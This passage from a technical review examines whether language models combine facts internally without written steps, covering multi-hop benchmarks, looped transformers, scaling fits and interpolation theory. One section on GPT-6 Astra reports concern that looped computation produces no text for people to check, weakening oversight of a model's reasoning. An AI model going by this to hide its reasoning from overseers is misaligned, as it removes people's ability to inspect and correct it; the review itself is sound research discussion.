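|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

For each extra fact a question combined, the model needed about ten times as many training examples, but those examples made up only half as large a share of all possible questions. The model can't have succeeded just by memorizing answers, though the test questions drew on the same set of facts as the training questions.

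Models need so much training data mainly because there are so many possible combinations of facts. Yao and colleagues needed 2 million questions to teach a model the full task of chaining four facts, but only 20,000 when they allowed just one relation in each of the first two steps. Teaching the model shorter chains first reduced the requirement for the full task to 100,000 questions. Models with up to 770 million parameters still needed large amounts of data.

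Inside the four-fact model, successive bridge entities mattered in successive layers, as the depth explanation predicts. Yao and colleagues also proved a lower limit on depth for cases where attention does not depend on the starting entity:

layers ≥ k / (8 · p · d · H)

Here *k* is the length of the chain, *p* the number of bits per stored number, *d* the width and *H* the number of attention heads in a layer. With 16-bit numbers, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the limit requires only one layer for any chain of realistic length. The experiments are better evidence than the proof for the claim that these models use their layers one step at a time.

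### Ruling out shortcuts

It is harder to tell whether a released language model has combined two facts. When asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model can correctly answer "the United States" just by associating her with that country. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that excludes such cases. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared together in any of them. They also removed questions the model still answered correctly with the person's name left out.

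Of the remaining questions where GPT-4o knew both facts, it answered 7.6% correctly at once and 92.8% with written steps. A version of the test without these precautions gave scores about three times as high. GPT-4o scored 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country but 5.7% when it was a year. The overall score is low partly because about 96% of the 7,232 questions involve years, while at most 166 involve countries. Yang and colleagues speculate that models see facts about a country together, or already combined, more often in training.

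Larger models did slightly better, with GPT-4o beating GPT-4o mini by 6.7 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro beating Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. The earlier paper *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) suggests why the gains were so small. It found that larger models were clearly better at finding the bridge entity, but not at using it for the second lookup.

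Models do seem to combine facts in a few cases. The training data of OLMo 7B is public, so Yang and colleagues could confirm that the starting point and the answer never appeared together in any training sequence. OLMo learned both facts for 110 questions and answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point in training. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before the combination.

### Two results on scale

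Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, found almost no two-hop ability in 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The prompt contained all the facts, listing three people with their birth years, then three others who each shared a birth year with someone on that list. The model had to give the birth year of a person in the second group. Nearly all the models scored within 5 points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text.

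The models scored 99% to 100% when the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, so they understood the format and could find a fact. Other wordings and other kinds of fact gave similar results. Since the facts were in the prompt, a missing second copy in the later layers can't explain the failure.

Leading commercial models do much better, even with facts they have to recall. For example, one question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. People rarely write about such facts together, and guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The table shows the percentage of such questions that two models immediately answered correctly in early 2026, with and without filler text (counting from 1 to 300) after the question.

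| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop ones. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so progress was not steady. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Any answer with visible reasoning counted as wrong, but hidden reasoning could still have inflated the scores.

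These scores don't contradict Allen-Zhu's, because the models and tests are so different. On a task closer to Allen-Zhu's, with tables of facts in the prompt and the problem repeated several times, Opus 4.5 followed two- and three-step chains perfectly. So at least one leading model can reliably do what models with 8 billion parameters can barely do. But size may not be the reason, since commercial models also differ in their data and training. Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions about facts in its prompt in Balesni and colleagues' tests, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as much text as most of Allen-Zhu's models.

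Errors seem to compound with each hop. If Gemini 3 Pro succeeds 60% of the time whenever it has to use one result to find the next, it should answer roughly 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, close to the actual 34%. It should then answer about 22% of four-hop questions, but every model scored at or near chance on those. The models may have run out of layers, though the four-hop questions may also have been harder in other ways.

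### What each explanation finds awkward

Coverage explains the failures better than the successes. Small models could not combine facts that their training data stated only separately, and putting two invented facts in the same document helped. But Llama 3 8B sometimes connected Nadia to Martin Odersky, and Gemini 3 Pro answered most questions of the Tesla type, where the training data is unlikely to contain the combination. Coverage could still explain these successes if the training data had used the second fact in other combinations. This claim is weaker, because it requires the data to cover each fact in the second position rather than each pair. It is also hard to distinguish from the claim that models have a general procedure that works only on facts with a second copy.

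The improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro is consistent with the view that newer and probably larger models learn general procedures for combining facts. But a fully general procedure would work on any facts the model can recall, and GPT-4o did no better than chance at combining invented facts unless it wrote out its reasoning. Among models with up to 774 million parameters, larger ones did no better than smaller ones.

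The design explanation correctly predicts that the second lookup fails and that comparisons succeed. However, forcing facts into the right layers did not help Llama 3 8B, while identity examples helped ordinary transformers without any change to their layers. Filler text also raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score by 14 points. The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel but add no layers, so a shortage of layers can't be the whole reason for its lower score without filler.

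The explanations fit the evidence better together. Combining facts takes extra capacity in this architecture because the later layers need their own usable copy of each fact. The training data determines which facts get that copy, and a larger model has room for more of them. As with the reversal curse, scale should then narrow the gap mainly for well-known facts. A network that ran the same layers twice could in principle use one copy, but the repetition alone may not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a plain looped transformer answered at most 1.2% of questions about facts that had never appeared in combination.

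## Does repeating the same layers close the gap?

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times in one forward pass. The output of the last layer goes back into the first, and after a set number of loops the network produces its token as usual. The language model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, has 22 layers and runs them twice, so each token goes through 44 layer applications. This total is the network's effective depth. Some designs loop only the middle layers and run a few others once, at the start and end. In that case

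effective depth = single-use layers + loops × repeated layers

Looping adds computation steps without adding parameters, and it lets the network use every fact stored in the repeated layers on each pass. The second effect could matter a great deal for two-hop questions. A looped network could identify Michelle on one pass and look up her birth year on the next, whereas an ordinary network seems to need a second copy of that fact.

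Any benefit from looping could come from the extra depth or from sharing layers, so researchers need two comparisons. If a network runs four layers twice, they can compare it with an ordinary four-layer network, which has the same number of parameters but half the effective depth, and with an ordinary eight-layer network, which has the same effective depth but twice as many layer parameters. If the eight-layer network does as well as the looped one, extra depth is enough to explain the benefit, but if the looped network does better, the sharing must have helped.

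### Facts that training never combined

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. They invented 2,000 entities with about 20 facts each, for a total of 40,000. They set aside 5% of these facts, which appeared in training only on their own, and built 273,600 two-hop training examples from the rest. The main test had nearly 2,000 questions, each combining two of the set-aside facts.

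| Network | Effective depth | Parameters in the layers | Learned to combine set-aside facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 4 | 28 million | No |
| 8 layers, run once | 8 | 57 million | No |
| 4 layers, run twice | 8 | 28 million | Yes |
| 4 layers, run 4 times | 16 | 28 million | Yes |
| 4 layers, run 8 times | 32 | 28 million | Yes |

The ordinary eight-layer network's accuracy on these questions stayed at zero however long it trained. The network that ran four layers twice learned to answer them, with the same effective depth and half the parameters. Neither depth nor capacity can explain that difference, which leaves layer sharing as the explanation. Further loops mainly made learning faster. The network needed about 7,000 passes through the training data with two loops and about 2,000 with four.

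Kohli and colleagues also found that when the eight-layer network combined facts it had practised combining, the bridge entity was readable by about layer 5. With set-aside facts, it became readable only at layer 7 or later, and the final answer never became readable. Part of the problem may therefore be that the network identifies the bridge entity too late to use it. A much deeper ordinary network would have more layers left after that point, but Kohli and colleagues did not try one on these questions. Lateness is probably not the whole problem, though, because Wang and colleagues' larger networks also failed, while giving the later layers practice helped Zhang and colleagues' network.

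Repeating layers does not always work. Zhang and Chen's looped transformer almost always failed on such questions. This may be because the ability appears very late in training. Kohli and colleagues' networks first memorized the training examples, then learned new combinations of practised facts, and began to combine the set-aside facts only after nearly perfecting the practised ones. If training had stopped at the second stage, looping would have appeared to fail.

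The delay is understandable because a looped network must also learn to produce Michelle as an answer at the end of one pass and use Michelle as the subject of a question at the start of the next. Balesni and colleagues suspected that language models represent an entity differently in those two roles. Kohli and colleagues used the same table of numbers to turn tokens into inputs and outputs into tokens, which may have helped the two representations match.

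### Longer chains

In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained networks on chains of facts, moving each network to longer chains only when it answered 95% of new questions correctly at the current length. The network that ran four layers eight times learned chains of up to 16 facts, or two layer applications per fact. The network that ran them six times learned chains of up to 13 facts, and an ordinary four-layer network learned chains of only two or three.

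A looped network can also run more loops in a test than it did in training. With the same number of loops as in training, the networks failed on chains longer than those they had trained on. With more loops, the network trained with eight went from solving chains of up to 16 facts to chains of up to 24, and the network trained with six went from 13 to 17. Networks trained with four loops or fewer did not improve.

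These figures overstate the effect of the loops, because the network with eight loops had also trained on longer chains. Kohli and colleagues therefore trained all the networks on chains of up to 12 facts. The network with six loops reached chains of 14 facts, and the one with eight reached 19. Another network, whose number of loops varied randomly between two and eight during training, also reached 19.

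Ordinary networks with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than the four-layer network, but shorter chains than looped networks of the same effective depth. None of the ordinary networks could handle chains longer than those in training. The looped networks could, but only with extra loops, so sharing layers was not enough by itself. On this task, a network needs both a procedure it can repeat and enough steps to carry it out.

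Too many loops hurt performance, a problem researchers call overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the score of the correct answer exceeded that of its strongest rival. This lead grew with each loop up to a peak and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so their answers were the first to become wrong. The lead shrank more slowly in the network trained on a random number of loops, but using more than 15 loops brought no further improvement. A rule that stops looping once the prediction is stable and confident avoids some of the damage.

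The results also depend on the network's starting parameters. The main experiments used starting parameters that made each loop leave its input unchanged at first. With standard starting parameters, five copies of a five-loop network behaved quite differently. Some handled longer chains when given more loops, one did not, and three got worse if they ran for too long.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the results seemed far more impressive, with networks trained on chains of up to 40 facts doing well on chains of 80. But when Kohli and colleagues altered the internal activations on a 60-step question, only changes near the end of the chain had much effect on the answer. The networks had learned to guess from the last few relations. This worked because several entities could share the same "teacher", for instance, so different chains kept merging, and after many steps the last few relations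 nearly determined the answer. The researchers then made every relation one-to-one, which stops chains from merging, and obtained the more modest figures above.

### Tasks for which depth is enough

On other tasks, ordinary networks of the same effective depth do as well as looped ones. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues compared the two on three artificial problems in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025). The table shows accuracy in percent.

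| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Ordinary network of equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| Following 32 links through a string of letters | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| School maths problems written in symbols | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

In the letter task, the network finds the previous occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

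These results show that depth matters much more than the number of parameters for such tasks, but they show no advantage from sharing beyond the saving in parameters. This is probably because every training example trains all the layers of an ordinary network on addition or on following links, so each layer can learn its own version of the operation. Kohli and colleagues' set-aside facts gave the later layers no such training. Sharing should therefore help most when the training data uses a skill or fact in only some of the places where the network will need it.

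The tests also provide little evidence about generalization gaps, because most of the problems were of the same kind as those in training. One exception was adding 24 numbers, since the training sums had 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. On that test, the looped layer scored 99.9% and the ordinary 12-layer network 100%, so neither had a gap to close.

### Storing facts and using them

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 layers and about 1 billion parameters. They tested the models on questions answered from memory, questions about a passage in the prompt, maths word problems, and small puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". The scores are percentages.

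| Model | Recall | Reading | Maths | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run once | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, run 6 times | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Running 12 layers twice closed 37% of the gap between the ordinary 12-layer and 24-layer models on recall and 56% on reading. On maths and puzzles, the looped model beat the 24-layer one. This pattern makes sense if storing facts takes parameters and working with facts in the prompt takes successive steps, because looping adds steps but not parameters. The looped models were worse than the 24-layer model at predicting text in general.

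The puzzles require only one or two lookups, so the 24-layer model had ample depth for them. Its lower score suggests that sharing weights between layers itself helps. Saunshi and colleagues tested this idea more directly by keeping all 24 layers separate but adding a training penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. Depth and the number of parameters stayed the same. The puzzle score rose from 47.5% to 57.2% and the maths score from 29.3% to 36.4%, with no loss in recall or text prediction.

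These differences may not be reliable. A weaker version of the same penalty lowered the puzzle score to 42.5%. Another group later trained smaller models with and without loops and found no consistent difference on puzzles or maths.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, took looping much further. They trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens. It runs two layers once, then four layers repeatedly, then two more once. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. They varied the number of loops during training so that users could later choose how much computation to spend on each token.

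The researchers also trained a version that made only one pass. After 180 billion tokens of training, it solved 1.8% of a set of school maths problems with written steps, while the looped model solved 9.0%. Looping added 7.4 points on a test that mostly requires recalling scientific facts but only 2.2 on difficult science questions, so Geiping and colleagues' claim that it helped most on harder tasks holds for the maths problems but not for these science tests. The single-pass version was also shallower, with an effective depth of 8, so this comparison can't separate the effects of depth and sharing either.

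On the difficult science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, but after about 32 loops when it contained 25 to 50. The model may have used the additional loops to draw more information from the prompt.

It is less clear that the loops replace a chain of thought. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn's internal activations on arithmetic problems and found little evidence of orderly hidden steps, though its methods could have missed them. On the school maths problems, the model was less accurate with added loops and no written steps than when it wrote the steps out.

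### What one repetition is worth

Each loop costs as much computation as running the same number of new layers. The practical question is how much of the benefit of new layers it provides. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured this by training 116 models with the same effective depth of 20. Some had 20 separate layers, and the others reached that depth by running a smaller block two, four or eight times. They fitted all the results with one formula:

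loss = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

Here N_once is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the repeated layers, r is the number of loops, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain at any scale, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a layer helps compared with adding a new one. It would be 1 if repeating helped as much and 0 if it didn't help at all.

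The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Take the model with two loops, which has 4 single-use layers and 8 repeated ones. Counting parameters in units of one layer, the part in brackets is

4 + 2^0.46 × 8 ≈ 4 + 1.38 × 8 ≈ 15

The model has 12 distinct layers, eight of which run twice. It predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 15 layers' worth of parameters, but takes as much computation to run as one with 20. Running the eight layers a second time helped about as much as adding three new layers. Using more loops is even less efficient. A model that runs two layers eight times and four layers once takes the same computation, but predicts only about as well as an ordinary model with 9 layers.

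How much a repetition helps depends on the design. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave the model two parallel channels to carry information from one loop to the next, φ rose to 0.65. When they used a common shortcut in which training corrects only the later loops, φ fell to 0.38. The shortcut still lowered the loss for a given amount of computing power, because it left more of that power for training on extra data. Huginn was trained with a shortcut of this kind, so its loops may have helped less than they could have.

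None of these figures measures a generalization gap, because the loss is averaged over ordinary text, which rarely contains unpractised combinations of rare facts. Looping can be an inefficient way to lower the loss and still let a network combine facts that an ordinary one can't, as it did in Kohli and colleagues' networks.

Repeating layers also looks better when memory is limited. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) kept parameters and data fixed and increased computation. A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a collection of benchmarks, close to the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. But the looped model ran the middle third of its layers eight times, which by a rough count takes twice as much computation per token as the larger model.

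Prairie and colleagues also fixed the number of parameters and the computing budget, so more loops meant less training data. On the smallest budget, looping did not improve a model with 140 million parameters, which scored 7.6 with two loops and 7.9 without looping. On a budget 64 times larger, it scored 16.2 with ten loops and 15.0 without. As the computing budget grows, a developer who cannot enlarge the model should therefore use some of that budget for loops rather than all of it for more data.

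Running these models for more loops than they were trained with brought almost no further gain, whereas extra loops did help in Kohli and colleagues' experiments with chains of facts. This may be because most ordinary text has no long chain for the extra loops to follow.

Looped models can also be hard to train. In Geiping and colleagues' first attempt, the model's internal states became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the previous loop's output, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. Prairie and colleagues trace another common failure to the way each loop scales the state it receives. If a loop multiplies part of the state by 1.1, that part grows 21-fold over 32 loops, whereas a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 3%. Their design forces the factor below 1.

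Looping also increases the time and memory needed to run a model. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop lengthens the wait for each token, and that the memory needed for earlier tokens normally grows in proportion to the number of loops.

SMELT, a design from September 2026, runs the middle half of its layers twice but makes them narrower, which keeps the computation per token about the same. It restores the lost parameters by adding "experts", small sub-networks of which each token uses only a few. Its developers estimate that it needs 6.8% to 18% less computation to train to the same loss as an ordinary model. This saving is consistent with Schwethelm and colleagues' result, in which looped models fell behind because they had fewer parameters.

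### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI may have used looping on a far larger scale. Shortly before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. The report caused alarm because the steps inside a loop produce no text for people to check.

OpenAI's response was ambiguous. In Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (2026), Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses some. But Pachocki didn't mention loops when he said that the depth of the computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said OpenAI would share more details later. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum analysis, infers that OpenAI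 has probably capped the number of loops well below what would be practical.

Kahn also writes that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The experiments above don't support a reduction that large. Looping mostly reduces the number of parameters, and each pass through a layer still takes the same amount of computation.

Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at combining facts without written steps. In September 2026 a researcher gave both models 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and told them to answer immediately. Each model gave 540 answers, at least 20 per prompt, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

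Four of the prompts form a series. In the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and answer with the element that has that atomic number. The others replace "Belgrade" with a description that takes more steps to resolve.

| Starting point of the question | Steps | Astra (%) | Sol (%) | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
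| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The same, through Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Sol's scores fall faster than they would if it had the same chance of success at each step. A score of 30% on three steps implies about 67% per step, and so about 20% on four steps, yet Sol got none of its 50 answers right. It may have run out of steps. The longer questions also all depend on identifying the same capital, which Sol may be unable to do without reasoning in writing.

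Looping is a plausible explanation for Astra's advantage. Kohli and colleagues' networks needed only two passes through their layers to combine facts that an ordinary network of equal depth could not combine. A model could therefore gain a great deal from reusing its layers even if its effective depth is no more than double GPT-4's, which would reconcile Pachocki's statement with the size of the improvement. OpenAI, however, attributes the advantage to Astra's greater general intelligence, not to recurrence.

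The comparison with Sol can't settle the matter, because Astra's data and training changed as well. The researcher made up many of the questions, so neither model is likely to have seen them before. But Astra may have had more practice at combining the same facts in other questions, or may recall each fact more reliably. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to train an ordinary model with Astra's effective depth on the same data in the same way, which nobody outside OpenAI could do.

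## Are interpolation and learning an algorithm different things?

Interpolation and learning an algorithm may be two descriptions of one process, depending on what interpolation means. People who favour the coverage explanation often say that neural networks only interpolate, filling in answers between the examples in their training data. The rival view is that larger networks learn algorithms, the general procedures described in earlier sections.

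### What counts as interpolation?

In the strict geometric sense, a model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of its training data. For points on a sheet of paper, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that this almost never happens with realistic data. They cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball with *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the number of training points exceeds about

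2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value.

Test pictures still mostly fall outside the hull of the training pictures when both are represented by a network's internal features instead of pixels. Balestriero and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet and picked 10 of its 512 features at random. About 90% of the ImageNet test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30 features, only 1% did. Networks still classify pictures outside the hull well, so being outside it is weak evidence that a network will fail.

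(Researchers also say that a model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly. That use of the word describes only the training data and implies nothing about new inputs.)

Most people use "interpolation" more loosely, to mean that a model does well on inputs close to its training examples and worse on distant ones. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) defended this view with small image classifiers. A second network compressed the 128 features in each classifier's last hidden layer to 8 numbers, or sometimes only 4, while preserving the classifier's accuracy. After this compression, nearly all the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 16 numbers only about half did, and distance to the nearest training image predicted errors better than whether an image lay inside the hull.

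The two findings are compatible because compression can unroll a curved shape. Any point on a circle lies outside the convex hull of the other points, but when each point is described by its angle, most lie between two others. Whether a point lies between others therefore depends on the representation, which a network learns during training.

### A table that nineteen cells complete

Suppose that every entry in a 10 by 10 table is the sum of a row value and a column value. A model sees only the first row and the first column, which together have 19 cells. These determine the other 81:

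entry(i, j) = entry(i, 1) + entry(1, j) − entry(1, 1)

If row 1 has the value 2, column 1 has 3, row 7 has 20 and column 8 has 50, the training entries include 23 at row 7, column 1; 52 at row 1, column 8; and 5 at row 1, column 1. The missing entry at row 7, column 8 is 23 + 52 − 5 = 70, which matches 20 + 50.

The 19 cells have to be well chosen. If the training data includes every cell where rows 1–5 meet columns 1–5 and every cell where rows 6–10 meet columns 6–10, it has 50 cells, but none of the others can be inferred from them because the two blocks share no row or column. Redhardt and colleagues call the missing condition connected support.

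Completing the table is interpolation if a cell's coordinates are its row value and its column value, because all the entries then lie on a flat surface and the model only has to find more points on it. The formula is also a rule that works for every cell, and applying it takes the same arithmetic as interpolating. Interpolation fails in a worse representation. For example, a model that averages the known cells in the same row and column, treating them as neighbours, would answer 37.5 instead of 70.

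Coverage can also be defined in different ways. Chang and colleagues define it in terms of swapping interchangeable fragments. If no two rows or columns have the same value, every swap changes the entry, so all 81 missing cells are uncovered under their definition. If coverage instead means that the data determines the answer, all 81 are covered. A model that completes the table is evidence against the coverage explanation only under the first, narrower definition.

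### Networks as kernel machines

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes the boldest case for a single process. A kernel machine answers a question *x* by comparing it with every training example:

y(x) = Σ aᵢ · K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here K measures how similar *x* is to the training example xᵢ, aᵢ is the weight of that example, and *b* is a starting value. Neural networks fit this form because of how they learn. A training step on one example adjusts the parameters to change the output for that example, and the same adjustment also changes the output for other inputs. How much it does so depends on the overlap of their gradients, the lists of how strongly each parameter affects each output. Adding up all the steps gives

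K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ) dt

where the integral runs over the whole of training. The final output is the untrained network's output plus a contribution from each training example. Domingos concludes that deep networks memorize their data and answer by matching new inputs against it.

A model can follow a rule despite this, as the additive table shows. If the model has one parameter for each row and one for each column, K is 1 for two cells that share only a row or only a column and 0 for cells that share neither. Predicting a new cell from the 19 known ones with this K gives exactly 70. Domingos also notes that distant inputs can be similar in this sense, like the peaks of a sine wave.

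The main criticism is that the theorem uses too loose a definition of a kernel machine. In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights aᵢ stay the same for every input, but here they change with *x*. Domingos acknowledges this, and Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, argue that it makes the weights difficult to interpret. They say that, strictly, only the rate at which the output changes during training has the form of a kernel machine. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, point out that any learning method is a kernel method if K may depend on the training data. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extended the theorem to the training methods that developers use, but this doesn't answer the objection, because K still changes as the network learns.

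### What a fixed measure of similarity cannot do

The theory makes much more definite predictions when K is fixed before training. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) studied kernel models in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. They proved that when inputs have two parts, the model's answer to any new combination is one value for the first part plus one value for the second. Such a model can therefore generalize to new pairs only on additive tasks.

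It can fall short even on those. The model may store part of each training answer under the whole combination, and that part is missing when the combination is new. Suppose that training includes *p* complete rows and *p* complete columns, and that the row and column values average zero, both overall and in the training set. The model then multiplies every unseen entry by

m = p·S / (1 + (p − 2)·S)

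where S is the share of the representation devoted to each single part. The most S can be is 0.5, which gives the right answers. If S is 0.4 and the model sees one row and one column, *m* is 2/3, so it predicts 4 where the true entry is 6, despite getting every training cell right. With five rows and five columns, *m* rises to 0.91.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same shrinkage in deep networks trained to add the values of two pictures. Adding rows and columns reduced it. According to the theory, it makes no difference whether new values lie between the training values or beyond them. The same was true of the networks, with one exception.

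A fixed kernel can't learn that equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and none of the four pairs below appeared in training. Because the score for each pair is a sum of two separate values,

score(A, C) + score(D, F) = score(A, F) + score(D, C)

Both pairs on the left are equivalent and should score high, while both on the right should score low, but these requirements cannot all be met. A deep network may escape this limit by changing its representation as it trains. Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other ways of learning could overcome the limits of fixed kernels, and give an initial example. But their main experiments with deep networks used tasks that fixed kernels can in principle solve.

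### Kernel machines that run algorithms

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, gave kernel machines a way to change their representation. In each round, their method fits the training data, measures which input features affect the answer most, and transforms the inputs to emphasize those features. On arithmetic modulo 61, the machine's training accuracy was 100% from the first round. Its accuracy on held-out questions stayed near zero for about eight rounds, then rose abruptly to 100%, much as it does in a neural network that groks.

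The machine had learned features with a cyclic pattern, a grid in which each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place. A standard kernel machine given random features with this pattern solved the task without learning any features itself. Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable cyclic features computes the same function as the circular procedure from Nanda and colleagues' network does when extended to all frequencies. In this case, matching against stored examples and running an algorithm are the same calculation. But the proof assumes that training includes every possible question, so it doesn't explain how the machine generalizes from only some of them.

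Even a fixed kernel can carry out an algorithm if something outside it repeats the steps in a loop. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) studies idealized networks of infinite width, whose kernel K stays fixed during training. Each training example is a template for one small step of binary addition, such as adding two bits or passing on a carry. On each pass through the loop, the network compares the current state of the sum with these templates and rounds the result to 0s and 1s.

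Forty templates are enough for adding two 10-bit numbers, although there are more than a million pairs of such numbers. The proof requires averaging over many networks and an encoding that keeps the templates from interfering with each other. A person must also break addition into steps beforehand, so the network learns to execute the algorithm but does not discover it.

### Exactness far from the data

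Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that interpolation and learning an algorithm are different. In their view, even a model that fits its training data well generalizes beyond the training distribution only if its calculation has the same structure as the process that generated the data.

The simplest examples use ReLU networks, a common type that can only produce functions made of straight pieces. A network trained on x² between −3 and 3 fits that range closely but continues beyond it in a nearly straight line, roughly 6x − 9 above x = 3. At x = 6 it gives about 27 instead of 36, and at x = 30 about 171 instead of 900. More examples between −3 and 3 improve the fit there but don't make the network's output curve outside that range. When the target is |x|, which consists of two straight pieces, the same type of network can stay accurate at any distance.

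Small errors can also build up when each step uses the result of the last. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies earlier errors by up to *L*, the total after *n* steps is at most

ε · (Lⁿ − 1) / (L − 1)

If each step adds an error of 0.0001 and *L* is 1.5, the total error could reach 0.66 after 20 steps, whereas exact steps would add none.

This criterion is too strict in two respects. Rocha and colleagues hold that rounding a fitted network's output doesn't make it exact, but Back de Luca and colleagues' networks stay exact because rounding removes each small error before the next step. The criterion also doesn't account for partial success. GraIL, one of the systems Rocha and colleagues discuss, makes useful predictions about unfamiliar entities even though it scores them by approximation.

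### Errors that do not grow, and steps that can be changed

A less demanding criterion is that errors should not grow with distance from the training data. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) describes a network that does not meet this criterion. The network learned a language in which each string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. When the strings got longer, it predicted the end increasingly early. The original evaluation did not reveal this because it covered only the 25 most frequent strings.

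Averages can hide such failures, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) argues more generally that good average performance doesn't imply that a model has learned an exact rule. But distance is not always the problem. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), networks trained to compute parity on strings of 100 bits scored between 48.6% and 54.3%, about the same as guessing. A method that used a language model to propose programs did recover the rule.

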